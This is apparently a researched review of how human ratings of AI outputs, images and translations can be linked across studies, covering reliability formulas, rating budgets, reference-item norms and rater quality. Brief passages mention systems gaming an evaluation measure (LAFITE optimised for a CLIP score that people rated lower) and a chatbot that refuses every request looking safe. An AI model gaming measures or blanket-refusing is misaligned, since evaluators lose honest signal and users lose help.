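In image quality research, many teams have published ratings of photographs on different scales. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets*, took about 40 images from each of 26 datasets and had one new group of people rate them all from 0 to 100. The new group's ratings connected all the datasets, so the original teams didn't have to rate one another's images.

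Yang and colleagues first checked whether the new ratings ranked each dataset's images in the same order as the old ones. They then excluded three datasets. Two had scores from comparisons between pairs of images, which don't guarantee that scores for different scenes are comparable. The third measured how beautiful the images were instead of their technical quality. The team kept another dataset that was also described as measuring beauty, because its scores correlated highly with technical quality.

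For each remaining dataset, they used about 30 of the images to fit a curve that converts old scores to the new scale without changing their order, and tested it on the other ten or so. The error stopped falling noticeably once they used 25 to 35 images to fit the curve. They then applied the curves to more than 500,000 images that the new group had never seen.

On average, the converted scores explained 75% of the variance in the new ratings of the test images, but the figure was over 90% for some datasets and only 32% for one. That dataset's scores were converted to the common scale, but they don't reliably predict how the new group would have rated its images. Laboratories that link ratings of AI outputs should therefore publish the fit for each study along with the converted scores.

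The linked scores were also somewhat more useful as training data than scores rescaled within each dataset. Yang and colleagues trained the same program to predict image quality, once on each kind of score. On pooled images from datasets it had not trained on, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.57 after training on linked scores and 0.54 after training on rescaled ones.

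## How many raters and items does a stable result need?

Two laboratories can only link their scores if each one's item averages are reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimated the reliability of the Dutch word norms from two halves of the raters, works for any number of ratings:

reliability of the average = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

K is the number of ratings per item, and r is the reliability of a single rating. The last column shows the standard error of an item's average rating, assuming that single ratings of the item have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

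| Ratings per item (K) | Reliability if r = 0.1 | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Reliability if r = 0.5 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 11.2 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.5 |

A laboratory can also use the formula to find how many ratings it needs. A reliability of 0.9 requires K = 9 × (1 − r) ÷ r, which is 21 ratings if r is 0.3 and 81 if r is 0.1. The psychiatrists who scored AI replies had a single-rater reliability of 0.269, so a panel would need about 25 psychiatrists to reach 0.9.

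The value of r depends on the items as well as the raters. With a standard deviation of 25 points for single ratings, an r of 0.3 means that the items' true averages have a standard deviation of about 16. If the laboratory rated only borderline replies, whose averages had a standard deviation of 8, r would fall to 0.09 and the laboratory would need 88 ratings per reply instead of 21. With the same number of ratings per reply, the standard error of each average would not change, but the replies would be harder to tell apart.

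More raters also can't remove a difference between rater pools. Suppose nurses would rate a reply 8 points higher than crowd workers if everyone in both pools rated it. With 25 raters from each pool, each average has a standard error of 5 points and the difference between them has a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily hide the gap. With 400 from each, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8, which makes the gap obvious but doesn't shrink it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

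### Scores for single items and comparisons of systems

A study can give precise overall results even if its scores for single items are too rough to publish as norms.

*SHOE* (2026), for example, proposes an automatic measure for programs that recognise what people do with objects. Five people rated the similarity of each of 500 pairs of actions from 0 to 4. The automatic scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.83, so 500 pairs were plenty to estimate the correlation. But the average for each pair had a standard error of 0.34. The paper calls this sufficient to distinguish meaningful differences between items, yet two averages would have to differ by about 0.94 points, almost a quarter of the scale, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

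Now suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots gives more harmful replies. Both answer the same N prompts, and each reply gets K ratings. If every rating contains independent noise, then

variance of the measured difference = D² ÷ N + 2 × S² ÷ (N × K)

where S is the standard deviation of single ratings of a reply, and D is how much the true difference between the chatbots varies from prompt to prompt. The budget fixes N × K, so the second part is the same however the developer spends it. The first part shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With 1,000 ratings for each chatbot, an S of 25 and a D of 20, the results are:

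| Prompts (N) | Ratings per reply (K) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 |

One rating per reply is best here, but it would be useless for norms because each reply's score would have a standard error of 25 points.

### The case for more ratings per item

Several papers from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommend collecting more ratings per item. They mostly study a different kind of comparison, in which two programs predict how people will rate items and researchers check which program's predictions are closer to the human ratings. A developer might compare two harm filters this way.

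Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated such comparisons. They fitted distributions to real ratings, including ratings of how toxic social media comments are, and drew artificial human ratings from them. Program A drew its answers from the same distributions as the people, while program B drew from slightly distorted ones. Since A really was better, any large enough study should find a significant difference. They looked for the study size at which the p-value fell below 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the programs were equally good.)

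A stable result for mean absolute error, a common measure, required at least 25 ratings per item with 1,000 items. Mean absolute error is the average distance, across items, between a program's average answer and the average human rating.

A small example shows why extra ratings per item help. Suppose human ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 25 points. Program A answers like a randomly chosen person, and program B does the same but 10 points too high. With one human rating and one answer from each program per item, A's average error is 28.2 points and B's is 29.3. A's error is large even though it answers just as people do, because two people would also disagree by about 28 points. With 25 human ratings and 25 answers from each program per item, the errors fall to 5.6 and 10.5. With a budget of 2,500 human ratings, the gap between the programs is about twice its standard error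 if there are 2,500 items with one rating each, but more than six times its standard error if there are 100 items with 25 ratings each.

For a measure called wins, though, Homan and colleagues found that adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Wins counts the items on which A's error is smaller than B's. If A's error on an item is 0.10 in one simulated study and 0.11 in the next, and B's is 0.12 in both, A wins the item both times. Extra ratings helped less because they would make the errors more precise without changing many of the wins.

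Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. Accuracy is how often a program's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full distributions, by adding up the differences between the share of human raters and the share of the program's answers in each category. These were the smallest budgets that gave a significant difference, with the value of K that gave the lowest p-value:

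| Data | Accuracy: ratings needed | K | Total variation: ratings needed | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough if researchers choose the right measure, usually with more than ten ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a 2026 summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty compare the choice between more items and more ratings per item to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

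But the best designs for total variation concentrate ratings on a few items much more heavily than the restaurant example does. A budget of 1,000 with 120 ratings per item covers about eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 ratings per item covers only one tweet. This works in the simulation because program B is slightly wrong on every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. A real filter might judge insults well and miss only dangerous medical advice, and eight items could easily include no medical advice.

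Raising K also didn't consistently help in the simulations. In one example with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, A beat B on total variation in 86% of simulated studies with one rating per comment, 77% with 25 ratings and 87% with 250. On accuracy, the share of studies in which A beat B fell from 86% to 23% over the same range. A larger K makes the most common human answer more stable, which raises both programs' accuracy and lets B catch up. With only ten comments at the highest K, the programs probably often tied.

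The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistic. Total variation had its lowest p-values with 40 to 240 ratings per item, but its narrowest confidence intervals with 1 to 8. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings because, they say, their budget didn't allow it.

### Keeping each rater's habits

These simulations treat every rating as if a new person gave it. In practice, one severe rater may score hundreds of items, which makes all those scores too high. If ten people rate every item and their severities have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average severity has a standard error of 4.7 points, and adding more items does not reduce it.

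Pandita and Welty, with two colleagues, tested how much this matters using a multi-level bootstrap. A bootstrap repeatedly draws artificial datasets from a real one, allowing the same item or rater to appear more than once, to see how much the results vary. They compared two versions on DICES, in which every rater had judged every conversation:

- With rater identity, they drew a set of conversations and a set of raters, then used each chosen rater's answers to all the chosen conversations. A severe rater stayed severe throughout.
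- Without rater identity, they drew new raters for each conversation, so one person's severity mostly averaged out.

They drew the human ratings and both programs' answers in the same way, then changed some of program B's answers at random. With 30% of B's answers changed and 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis accounted for rater identity and 0.019 when it didn't. Both are below 0.05, so a researcher would reach the same conclusion, but ignoring rater identity makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With only 20% of B's answers changed, 25,000 ratings seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy when rater identity was ignored, but no number of ratings up to 50,000 was enough when it was included.

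The toxicity data came in batches of 20 comments, and the same five people rated every comment in a batch. When the bootstrap kept these batches together, the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 with accuracy as the metric, but only from 500 to 1,000 with mean absolute error. The best K stayed at 1 for accuracy and rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error.

These values of K may be unreliable because each toxic comment had only five real raters, so a bootstrap with 20 ratings per comment repeats the same people's answers. When Pandita and Welty cut DICES down to five raters, its results came to resemble those for the toxicity data, which suggests that the small number of raters affected where K = 1 was best.

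In the DICES version of the bootstrap with rater identity, K is also the total number of raters in the study, so setting K to 1 would mean that one person rated everything, which is risky. A laboratory could instead collect one rating per reply and divide the replies among a hundred people, but this version doesn't test that design.

### Rankings that stay the same

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied a task closer to choosing between two chatbots. Professional translators marked errors in translations by 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, and a formula turned the number and seriousness of the errors into scores. For each of 181 documents, the same three people assessed every system's translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments.

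The team drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether they ranked the systems consistently. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that every significant difference in one study has the same direction in another. Suppose system A is significantly better than B and C in one study, but B and C don't differ significantly. A repeat that ranks them A, C, B counts as stable because A is still ahead of both, but a repeat that ranks them B, A, C doesn't, because B is now ahead of A. A single reversal counts as failure, even among dozens of differences. But a study too small to find any significant differences counts as stable, so researchers should also check how many differences a design detects.

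Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater improved stability the most. For German, it roughly doubled stability compared with distributing translations without restriction. With this grouping, a rater's leniency affects every system equally. Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though usually less.

The findings on workload were contradictory. Rankings were more stable in the German dataset when every rater did an equal share, but more stable in the Chinese dataset when a few raters did most of the rating. Across all their shared documents, pairs of Chinese raters ranked the systems more similarly than pairs of German raters did (rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.69), but they agreed less on single documents (0.29 and 0.40). Riley and colleagues think that a Chinese rater who saw many documents would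 arrive at much the same ranking as anyone else, while one who saw only a few would add noise. They still recommend equal shares, combined with clear guidelines and training, but this advice is less certain than the advice on grouping because only one of the two datasets supports it.

Adjusting for the average and spread of each rater's scores also made rankings more stable. The adjustment helped most when the study had not grouped the translations or had divided the work unevenly.

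Finally, the team compared one rating per translation with two ratings on half as many documents, and one rating was consistently more stable in both languages. They could not test more than three ratings per translation, and they warn that the result may not hold for non-expert raters. The simulated studies all drew on the same six or seven people per language, so they don't measure how stable a ranking would be if another laboratory recruited its own raters.

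### Why the advice differs

Riley and colleagues rank systems by average score, so an unfairly low score for one translation and an unfairly high score for another tend to cancel. Mean absolute error and total variation are distances, which can't be negative, so noise in one item's ratings can't cancel noise in another's. More items make the average distance more precise, but only more ratings per item reduce the part of it that comes from noise.

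Accuracy is a special case because it reduces each item's ratings to a single label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that when researchers compare two programs that answer yes or no, one label per item gives the best chance of finding the more accurate program, as long as the budget is large enough. Suppose each person labels an item correctly 70% of the time, so a majority vote of three is correct 78.4% of the time. If one program is 5 percentage points more accurate than the other, the measured gap averages 2 points with single labels and 2.8 with majority votes, an increase of 42%. But with majority votes, the same number of labels covers only a third as many items, which increases the noise by about 73%.

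The theorem has exceptions, such as when new items are expensive or when people's mistakes favour the worse program. It also assumes that every item has a correct label, which most people would choose. If 40% of people find the antidepressant reply harmful, Dorner and Hardt's model treats their answers as mistakes. That suits a developer who wants a filter to follow the majority, but not one who wants to predict how many users will object.

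The best way to divide a rating budget also depends on the objective, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), for example, used crowd workers to help test explanations of what individual neurons in an AI system respond to. For the planned budget, one or two raters per input gave the lowest error, depending on how the team combined the answers, so it chose two raters and 90 inputs per neuron.

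A developer comparing the average harm of two chatbots should therefore use many prompts, have the same rater judge both replies to each prompt, and divide the prompts among many raters. One rating per reply is usually enough for this comparison. A laboratory that wants to publish a score for each reply, or the share of people who find it harmful, needs dozens of ratings per reply.

A laboratory should first run a pilot in which several people rate the same small sample of replies, because single ratings can't show how much raters disagree. It can then use the variances from the pilot to work out how many items and raters the full study needs, a step that generalizability theory calls a D-study. Suppose the variance in the pilot is 270 between replies, 125 between raters' severities, and 500 for everything else. To order the replies with a reliability of 0.9, the laboratory needs 17 raters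 if each rates every reply, because severity then affects all the replies equally. If different people rate different replies, it needs 21 ratings per reply. To estimate a reply's average score with a standard error of 5 points, it needs 25 ratings per reply in both designs, because severity still shifts the level of the scores.

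## What would norms for AI outputs look like, and what could make them fail?

There doesn't seem to be a published set of chatbot replies with normative ratings that other laboratories re-rate in their own studies. *PluriHarms* comes close, but its items are users' prompts rather than replies. The design below combines practices from word norms, educational testing and AI evaluation, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

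| Part of the norm set | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Items | 600 fixed conversations that end in a chatbot reply |
| Qualities | Harm and helpfulness, each with its own definition and question |
| Scale | 1 to 7, with a label and an example reply for every point |
| Rater pool | US adults recruited online, matched to the census by age and sex |
| Ratings | 100 people per item |
| Published data | Instructions, interface, dates and every individual rating of the public items, with an anonymous identifier for each rater |
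| Reference items | 400 public and 200 hidden |
| Use | Every new study mixes at least 40 reference items in with its own |

The question about harm could be "If the user acted on this reply, how bad would the consequences be?", so that raters don't have to guess how likely the user is to act on it. For helpfulness, the question could be "How far would this reply help the user do what they asked?" The example replies on the scale can't also be used as reference items, because raters would already know their intended scores.

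An independent organisation would hold the hidden items. It could add some to a laboratory's rating task through its own web page and calculate the conversion itself, so the laboratory's developers would never see the items or their norms.

The cost seems manageable. If a rater needs a minute to read a reply and answer both questions, collecting the norms would take 1,000 hours. At $15 an hour, raters would cost $15,000 for one rater pool, before fees and staff.

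### Rating 40 reference items in a new study

Suppose a laboratory wants to give a new chatbot a harm score based on 200 of its replies. It adds 30 public and 10 hidden reference items and recruits 100 people. Each person rates 50 of the new replies and 10 of the reference items, in random order, so every item gets 25 ratings.

| | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 40 reference items, according to the norms | 3.6 |
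| 40 reference items, according to the laboratory's raters | 3.9 |
| 200 new replies, according to the laboratory's raters | 3.2 |

If the reference items' averages are equally spread out in both studies, subtracting 0.3 is enough to link the studies, and the new chatbot scores 2.9 on the norms' scale.

The laboratory also has to report how uncertain this score is. Suppose that after the subtraction, the differences between its averages for single reference items and the norms have a standard deviation of 0.42. The constant then has a standard error of 0.42/√40, or 0.07. If the averages for the 200 new replies have a standard deviation of 1.2, the choice of prompts adds a standard error of 0.08. The combined standard error is 0.11, so the laboratory can report a score of 2.9 with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 3.1. The severity of these particular raters mostly cancels because the same people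 rated both sets of items.

The score of a single reply is much less certain. Its typical error is about 0.4 points, so a reply with a converted score of 3.5 could plausibly have a norm anywhere from 2.7 to 4.3. The laboratory can compare its chatbot with another one, but it can't confidently say whether this reply's norm is above or below a threshold of 4.

The organisation should also calculate the constant twice, once from the public items and once from the hidden items. With these numbers, a gap of more than about 0.3 between the two would be unlikely to occur by chance, and someone should find out what caused it.

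### Questionnaires for AI-written stories

The design assumes that harm and helpfulness are each a single quality that one question can measure. *The AI story scale (AISS)* (Marcel Wiechmann, 2023) questions a similar assumption about stories. Readers asked how interesting a story is may not judge interest separately, and their answers could depend on how creative or fast-paced they find it.

Wiechmann therefore followed the methods psychologists use to build questionnaires. The researcher writes many questions, has people answer them about real texts, and uses exploratory factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Each group becomes a dimension of the scale, ideally with four to six questions, and new studies then test whether the same groups appear again.

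The AI Story Scale has not completed the last step. Wiechmann describes it as reliable and valid but lists only the study that produced it, and calls the work a hobby project. Some of the groups could have arisen by chance in that sample. The scale also has no norms, so a researcher whose stories average 4 can't look up whether this is high for AI-written fiction.

Later teams have proposed scales of their own. Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, rate a story's effects on its readers, such as empathy. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) rates adherence to the topic, novelty, technical quality and emotional resonance. It reports that features that make a story seem more creative don't necessarily make it more enjoyable. That is a reason to rate creativity and enjoyment separately, although the study's 12 stories all came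 from one model. Because the 2026 study generated its own stories, nobody can convert its scores to either of the earlier scales.

### Shared protocols for generated images

Researchers who study image generators have gone further towards a fixed protocol. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 papers and found that 20 included human ratings, but none of those reported how well raters agreed. They then designed a standard task in which crowd workers rate how real an image looks (fidelity) and how well it matches its caption (alignment), both from 1 to 5.

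They tested two versions of the wording on 200 images, half of them real photographs. One used the usual vague labels. The other used more specific labels for alignment and asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated instead of asking about its overall quality. With the specific version, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity. The gain for fidelity could come from the new question as well as the new labels.

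The choice of raters mattered just as much. The team repeated the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk with different entry requirements:

| Requirement | Median time per image | Alpha for fidelity | Average fidelity, generated images | Average fidelity, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience on the site | 12 seconds | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, and located in an English-speaking country | 16 seconds | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
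| Experience, location and a short test | 20 seconds | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Amazon's "Masters" status | 25 seconds | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Adding the location requirement lowered the generated images' score by almost a full point but the photographs' score by only 0.35, so subtracting a constant would not make the first two groups' ratings comparable. A norm set has to state entry requirements like these when it describes its rater pool, because "crowd workers" could describe the raters in any row of the table.

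Otani and colleagues released their interface and the ratings of each image, so another laboratory can copy the task. But they did not choose a set of images for later studies to rate again, which makes it hard to check whether new raters are as strict as the original ones.

*ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) also fixed the inputs. It compared about 30 models on seven tasks, such as editing a photograph according to written instructions, with 102 to 197 test cases per task. Raters used a checklist to give each image two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, one for how well it followed its instructions and one for how good it looked. The overall score is the square root of their product.

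This formula prevents a model from doing well by ignoring the task. An editing program called Text2Live often returned the original photograph unchanged. It scored 0.82 for quality but 0.02 for following instructions, so its overall score was 0.02. A chatbot that refuses every request can similarly get good harm ratings, because it will rarely say anything dangerous. Studies that use harm norms should therefore report helpfulness alongside harm.

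Ku and colleagues rate each model separately so that they can reuse old results when a new model appears. But each model had only three raters, and a new model could easily get three stricter ones. DALL-E 3 leads Midjourney by 0.76 to 0.73, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07. If every group of raters also scored the same few reference images, the team could estimate how much of a gap like this came from the raters.

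### Twenty years of shared translation ratings

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and the workshop it grew out of have compared translation systems since 2006. Each year, many teams translate the same texts and people judge the results. The judging method has changed several times. Raters used to rank translations of the same text against each other, and later scored them one at a time. In 2024, WMT adopted error span annotation (ESA), in which raters mark each error as minor or major and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

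The 2025 edition introduced something close to reference items. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed control task for each language, which every rater completes once. This task replaced earlier quality checks, which were costly and unreliable. Because everyone rates the same passages, the organisers can estimate each rater's severity and consistency. Correlations between raters on these tasks ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for translations into Egyptian Arabic.

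The control tasks connect raters within one language and one year. WMT collects new texts every year and doesn't seem to reuse any rated passages. If the average score rises from one year to the next, the systems may have improved, the texts may have been easier, or the raters may have been more lenient.

Scores can also change because the rating method changes. WMT (2026) has announced that this year's ratings will use contrastive ESA, in which raters see several translations at once but still score each one. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on ten English-to-Japanese translators, one of them human. The average score was 72.9 when raters saw one translation at a time, 79.7 when they saw two and 76.9 when they saw three. If one edition of WMT had shown raters one translation at a time and the next had shown them two, readers could have mistaken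 a gain of almost 7 points for progress. WMT could prevent this by having people rate some old translations with both methods whenever it switches.

Zouhar and colleagues also tested new instructions with a tutorial, scores in steps of 5, and a description for each part of the scale. A score from 45 to 60, for example, means the translation is usable only after substantial revision. In a small comparison with one translation per screen, the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The researchers also claim that smaller samples of the ratings reproduced the ranking of systems better, but the figure they report fell from 0.964 to 0.962. Because they made all the changes at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

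A harm scale could use similar descriptions, based on what would happen to the user. A 3 might mean that the user loses some time or money, and a 6 that they probably need hospital treatment.

### Words stay the same, but replies don't

Many experiments can use the same word, but a chatbot may never give the same reply twice. A laboratory can therefore use norms to interpret a score of 4, but not to look up the score of a new reply.

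This makes norms less valuable for AI outputs than for words. A psycholinguist can look up a word's norm instead of running a rating study. The laboratory in the example above still had to collect 5,000 ratings of its own replies. Another 1,000 ratings, of the reference items, allowed it to compare its score with those of other laboratories.

The conversion could also fail for new kinds of output. If every reference item is a short answer to a question, the set can't show how raters would score a 50-page report or a record of the actions an AI agent took on someone's computer. The organisation that maintains the norms would have to add reference items for each new kind of output. It would also have to test the conversion before anyone relied on it, because conversions can vary a lot in quality, as they did for the linked image ratings.

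### Harm depends on the user

Advice on reducing an antidepressant dose may be fairly safe for an adult who has felt well for a year but dangerous for a 15-year-old who has mentioned suicide. Raters who know nothing about the user have to imagine one, and they may imagine different people.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) present an open platform with 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. For each measure, a language model plays a teenage or adult user in a six-turn conversation with a chatbot. Across 48,540 conversations with ten chatbots, the results differed between the teen and adult versions.

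These conversations can't serve as norms in their present form. The simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot says, so every conversation is different, and another language model does the scoring. Experts reviewed some of that model's decisions, and their majority view matched 83.3% of them.

A norm set could use matched versions that change only what raters are told about the user. Two groups would rate the same reply to the same question, one told that the user is an adult and the other that the user is a teenager. The difference between their average ratings would show how much the user's age matters for that reply. The set can include only a few such versions, so laboratories should choose the details most likely to change the rating, such as age, illness or signs of crisis.

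Even then, the norm would describe how harmful people expect a reply to be. To learn whether such replies do harm, researchers would have to follow the people who receive them.

### Norms can go out of date

People who use better chatbots may come to expect more from them. A reply that raters in 2023 considered very helpful could seem mediocre to raters in 2026, and a laboratory that compared new ratings with the old norm would underestimate its new chatbot.

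The evidence that people's standards rise as they see better outputs is indirect. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored slightly lower when a better one was on the same screen. The effect was very small, but years of daily AI use might change standards more than one neighbouring translation does. Researchers could test this by asking a new group of people, recruited with the same entry requirements, to rerate the images from 2022-era generators for which Otani and colleagues published ratings. Lower fidelity scores than in the original study would suggest that standards had risen.

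Norms should therefore carry a date, and their maintainers should have new raters score a sample of the items every year. Suppose raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and 100 people rate the whole sample each time. The change in the average would then have a standard error of about 0.11, so a fall of 0.3 points would be hard to explain by chance.

If standards do rise, researchers may need both the old and the new norms. To find out whether chatbots improved between 2023 and 2026, they should convert all the scores to one year's scale. A developer who wants to know whether people are satisfied today should use the latest norms.

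New test items can hide progress in a similar way. Kocmi and colleagues chose harder texts in 2025 because translation systems had become so good. Harder texts make it easier to tell the best systems apart, but average scores may fall even as the systems improve. Reference items that stay the same from year to year would help show whether scores fell because the texts were harder or because the raters were stricter.

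### When reference items leak

Anything on the public internet can end up in a chatbot's training data. This can directly inflate a benchmark score, because the chatbot may have memorised the answers. Reference items are less vulnerable to this because they are used to calibrate raters, and knowing that an old reply has a norm of 3.6 doesn't make a chatbot's new replies better.

The danger is greater if a laboratory tests its chatbot on the reference items' prompts, because a developer could train the chatbot to imitate the best-rated replies to them. Laboratories should therefore test with other prompts.

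People sometimes give poor ratings to a system trained to do well on a particular measure. Otani and colleagues describe LAFITE, an image generator trained with CLIP, the program behind an automatic score for how well images match their captions. LAFITE scored 0.82 on this measure and real photographs scored 0.76, but people gave LAFITE 3.73 out of 5 for alignment with the captions and the photographs 4.78. Developers could also train systems to score well on any program that learns to imitate the public norms.

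Recent material offers some protection. For its 2025 test, WMT chose news articles from February 2025 and an amateur story from April 2025. But the Japanese literary texts came from 1938 and 1942. The organisers chose them partly because they had only recently appeared on one online archive, though the stories could easily have been available elsewhere for years.

Hidden items can leak too, since raters can copy them. The organisation could publish some of them each year and replace them with new ones, after one group of people has rated both the old and new items.

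### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters may paste a reply into a chatbot and submit the score it suggests. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when paid to summarise medical abstracts. Fewer raters may cheat when giving scores, because scoring takes less effort than writing a summary, but long replies make cheating more tempting. Otani and colleagues note that crowd workers commonly use software to get through tasks faster. They found traces of such software in their own study's submission records, though it seemed to automate accepting tasks rather than answering them.

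Ordinary quality checks could miss raters who consult a chatbot. Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another and give consistent answers when an item appears twice, so agreement and split-half reliability could both rise. A laboratory that excluded raters who disagree with the majority might remove the people who did the work themselves.

Comparing ratings of the public and hidden reference items can help here. If the chatbot has learned the public norms, its users' ratings will match the norms more closely on the public items. This test won't work if the chatbot hasn't learned them. A more reliable check is to have a few dozen people from the same pool rate the reference items under supervision, without access to other software, and compare their averages with those of the online raters.

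### Reproducible ratings of the wrong thing

Raters can also do their honest best and miss serious problems. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had two new groups of people evaluate English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test. One group consisted of in-house evaluators with good English, who used WMT's method. The other consisted of 13 professional translators, who used a more detailed method with separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The translations came from seven systems and a human translator:

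| | WMT's raters | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Average score out of 100 | 86.7 | 70.9 | 78.3 |

WMT's raters and the in-house evaluators scored the same translations on the same scale, yet their averages differed by almost 16 points. Another group that spent half a minute per passage might well have reproduced the average of 86.7, because its members would probably have missed the same errors.

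Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter more than the method, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the raters. The in-house evaluators saw all eight translations together and had extra examples of errors, either of which could have helped them find more. Some of the additional errors may also be matters of taste. Most of the team works at Yandex, whose system was one of the seven. The order of the systems changed much less than the scores, and the same three systems took the last three places every time.

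Raters of chatbot replies face a harder version of this problem. A translator can compare a translation with the original, but a rater reading a confident paragraph about drug interactions may have nothing to compare it with. Longer replies may also seem more helpful just because they contain more, and one set of guidelines in the study by Lee and colleagues encouraged raters to reward length.

Laboratories can test for these biases by including pairs of reference items. One pair could contain the same medical advice with and without a dangerous error that a pharmacist has confirmed. If raters give both versions the same score for harm, their ratings don't depend on whether the advice is safe. Another pair could contain a short reply and the same reply padded with repetition. If the padded version scores higher for helpfulness, the difference would show how much raters reward length.

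To fix a failure on the first pair, the laboratory would have to give raters more time and reliable sources, or have specialists check the facts and show raters the results before they judge harm. Adding raters from the same pool would not help. Using specialists changes the question slightly, because users won't see their notes, but it measures the consequences of the advice better than asking people who can't tell that it is wrong.

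Asking raters only about errors can miss other qualities. In WMT's 2025 results, literary translations scored highest on average, although literature is supposed to be hard to translate. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the literary texts may have been easier than the others, or that a translation without mistakes can score well even if it loses the author's voice. A chatbot reply can also be free of errors and still be useless to the person who asked, so a factual check can't replace a rating of helpfulness.

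## Can language models supply or extend the norms?

Human norms never cover every item, and adding items takes time. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) reports that large sets of word norms have needed 800 to 2,000 raters and 6 to 15 weeks. A language model is far faster, and researchers have used one to estimate scores for over 100,000 Spanish words. Another laboratory can also rerun the same model with the same prompt and settings, as long as the model is still available.

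A laboratory could use model ratings in three ways:

| Use | What people still rate | What the laboratory has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing raters | Nothing in the new study | Whether the model's scores match people's for this quality and rater pool |
| Extending norms | Some of the items | Whether the model predicts human ratings of items it has not seen |
| Checking a model judge | The reference items | Whether the judge's scores for the reference items match the norms |

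Even a laboratory that wants to replace raters needs human ratings from somewhere, because it has nothing else to test the model against.

### Model ratings of words and metaphors

Models rate single words fairly well. *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence* (Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Trott in which GPT-4's ratings for qualities such as concreteness and valence correlated with human norms at over 0.80. Metaphors are harder to rate because the rater has to work out what several words mean together.

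Mangiaterra and colleagues had three OpenAI models rate 687 English and Italian metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", using almost the same instructions as the original human raters. They used OpenAI's API, which let them turn off most of the randomness in the answers. For each metaphor, they averaged each model's three most likely answers, weighted by probability. For "Evolution is a lottery", one model assigned probabilities of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to a 3 and 0.037 to a 1, so its final rating was 2.16.

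They also collected ratings from one model, GPT-4o mini, through the ChatGPT website, where they could not control the randomness. They repeated every session once:

| Quality | GPT-4o with human raters | GPT-4o, two API sessions | GPT-4o mini, two ChatGPT sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Familiarity, English | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
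| Imageability, English | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
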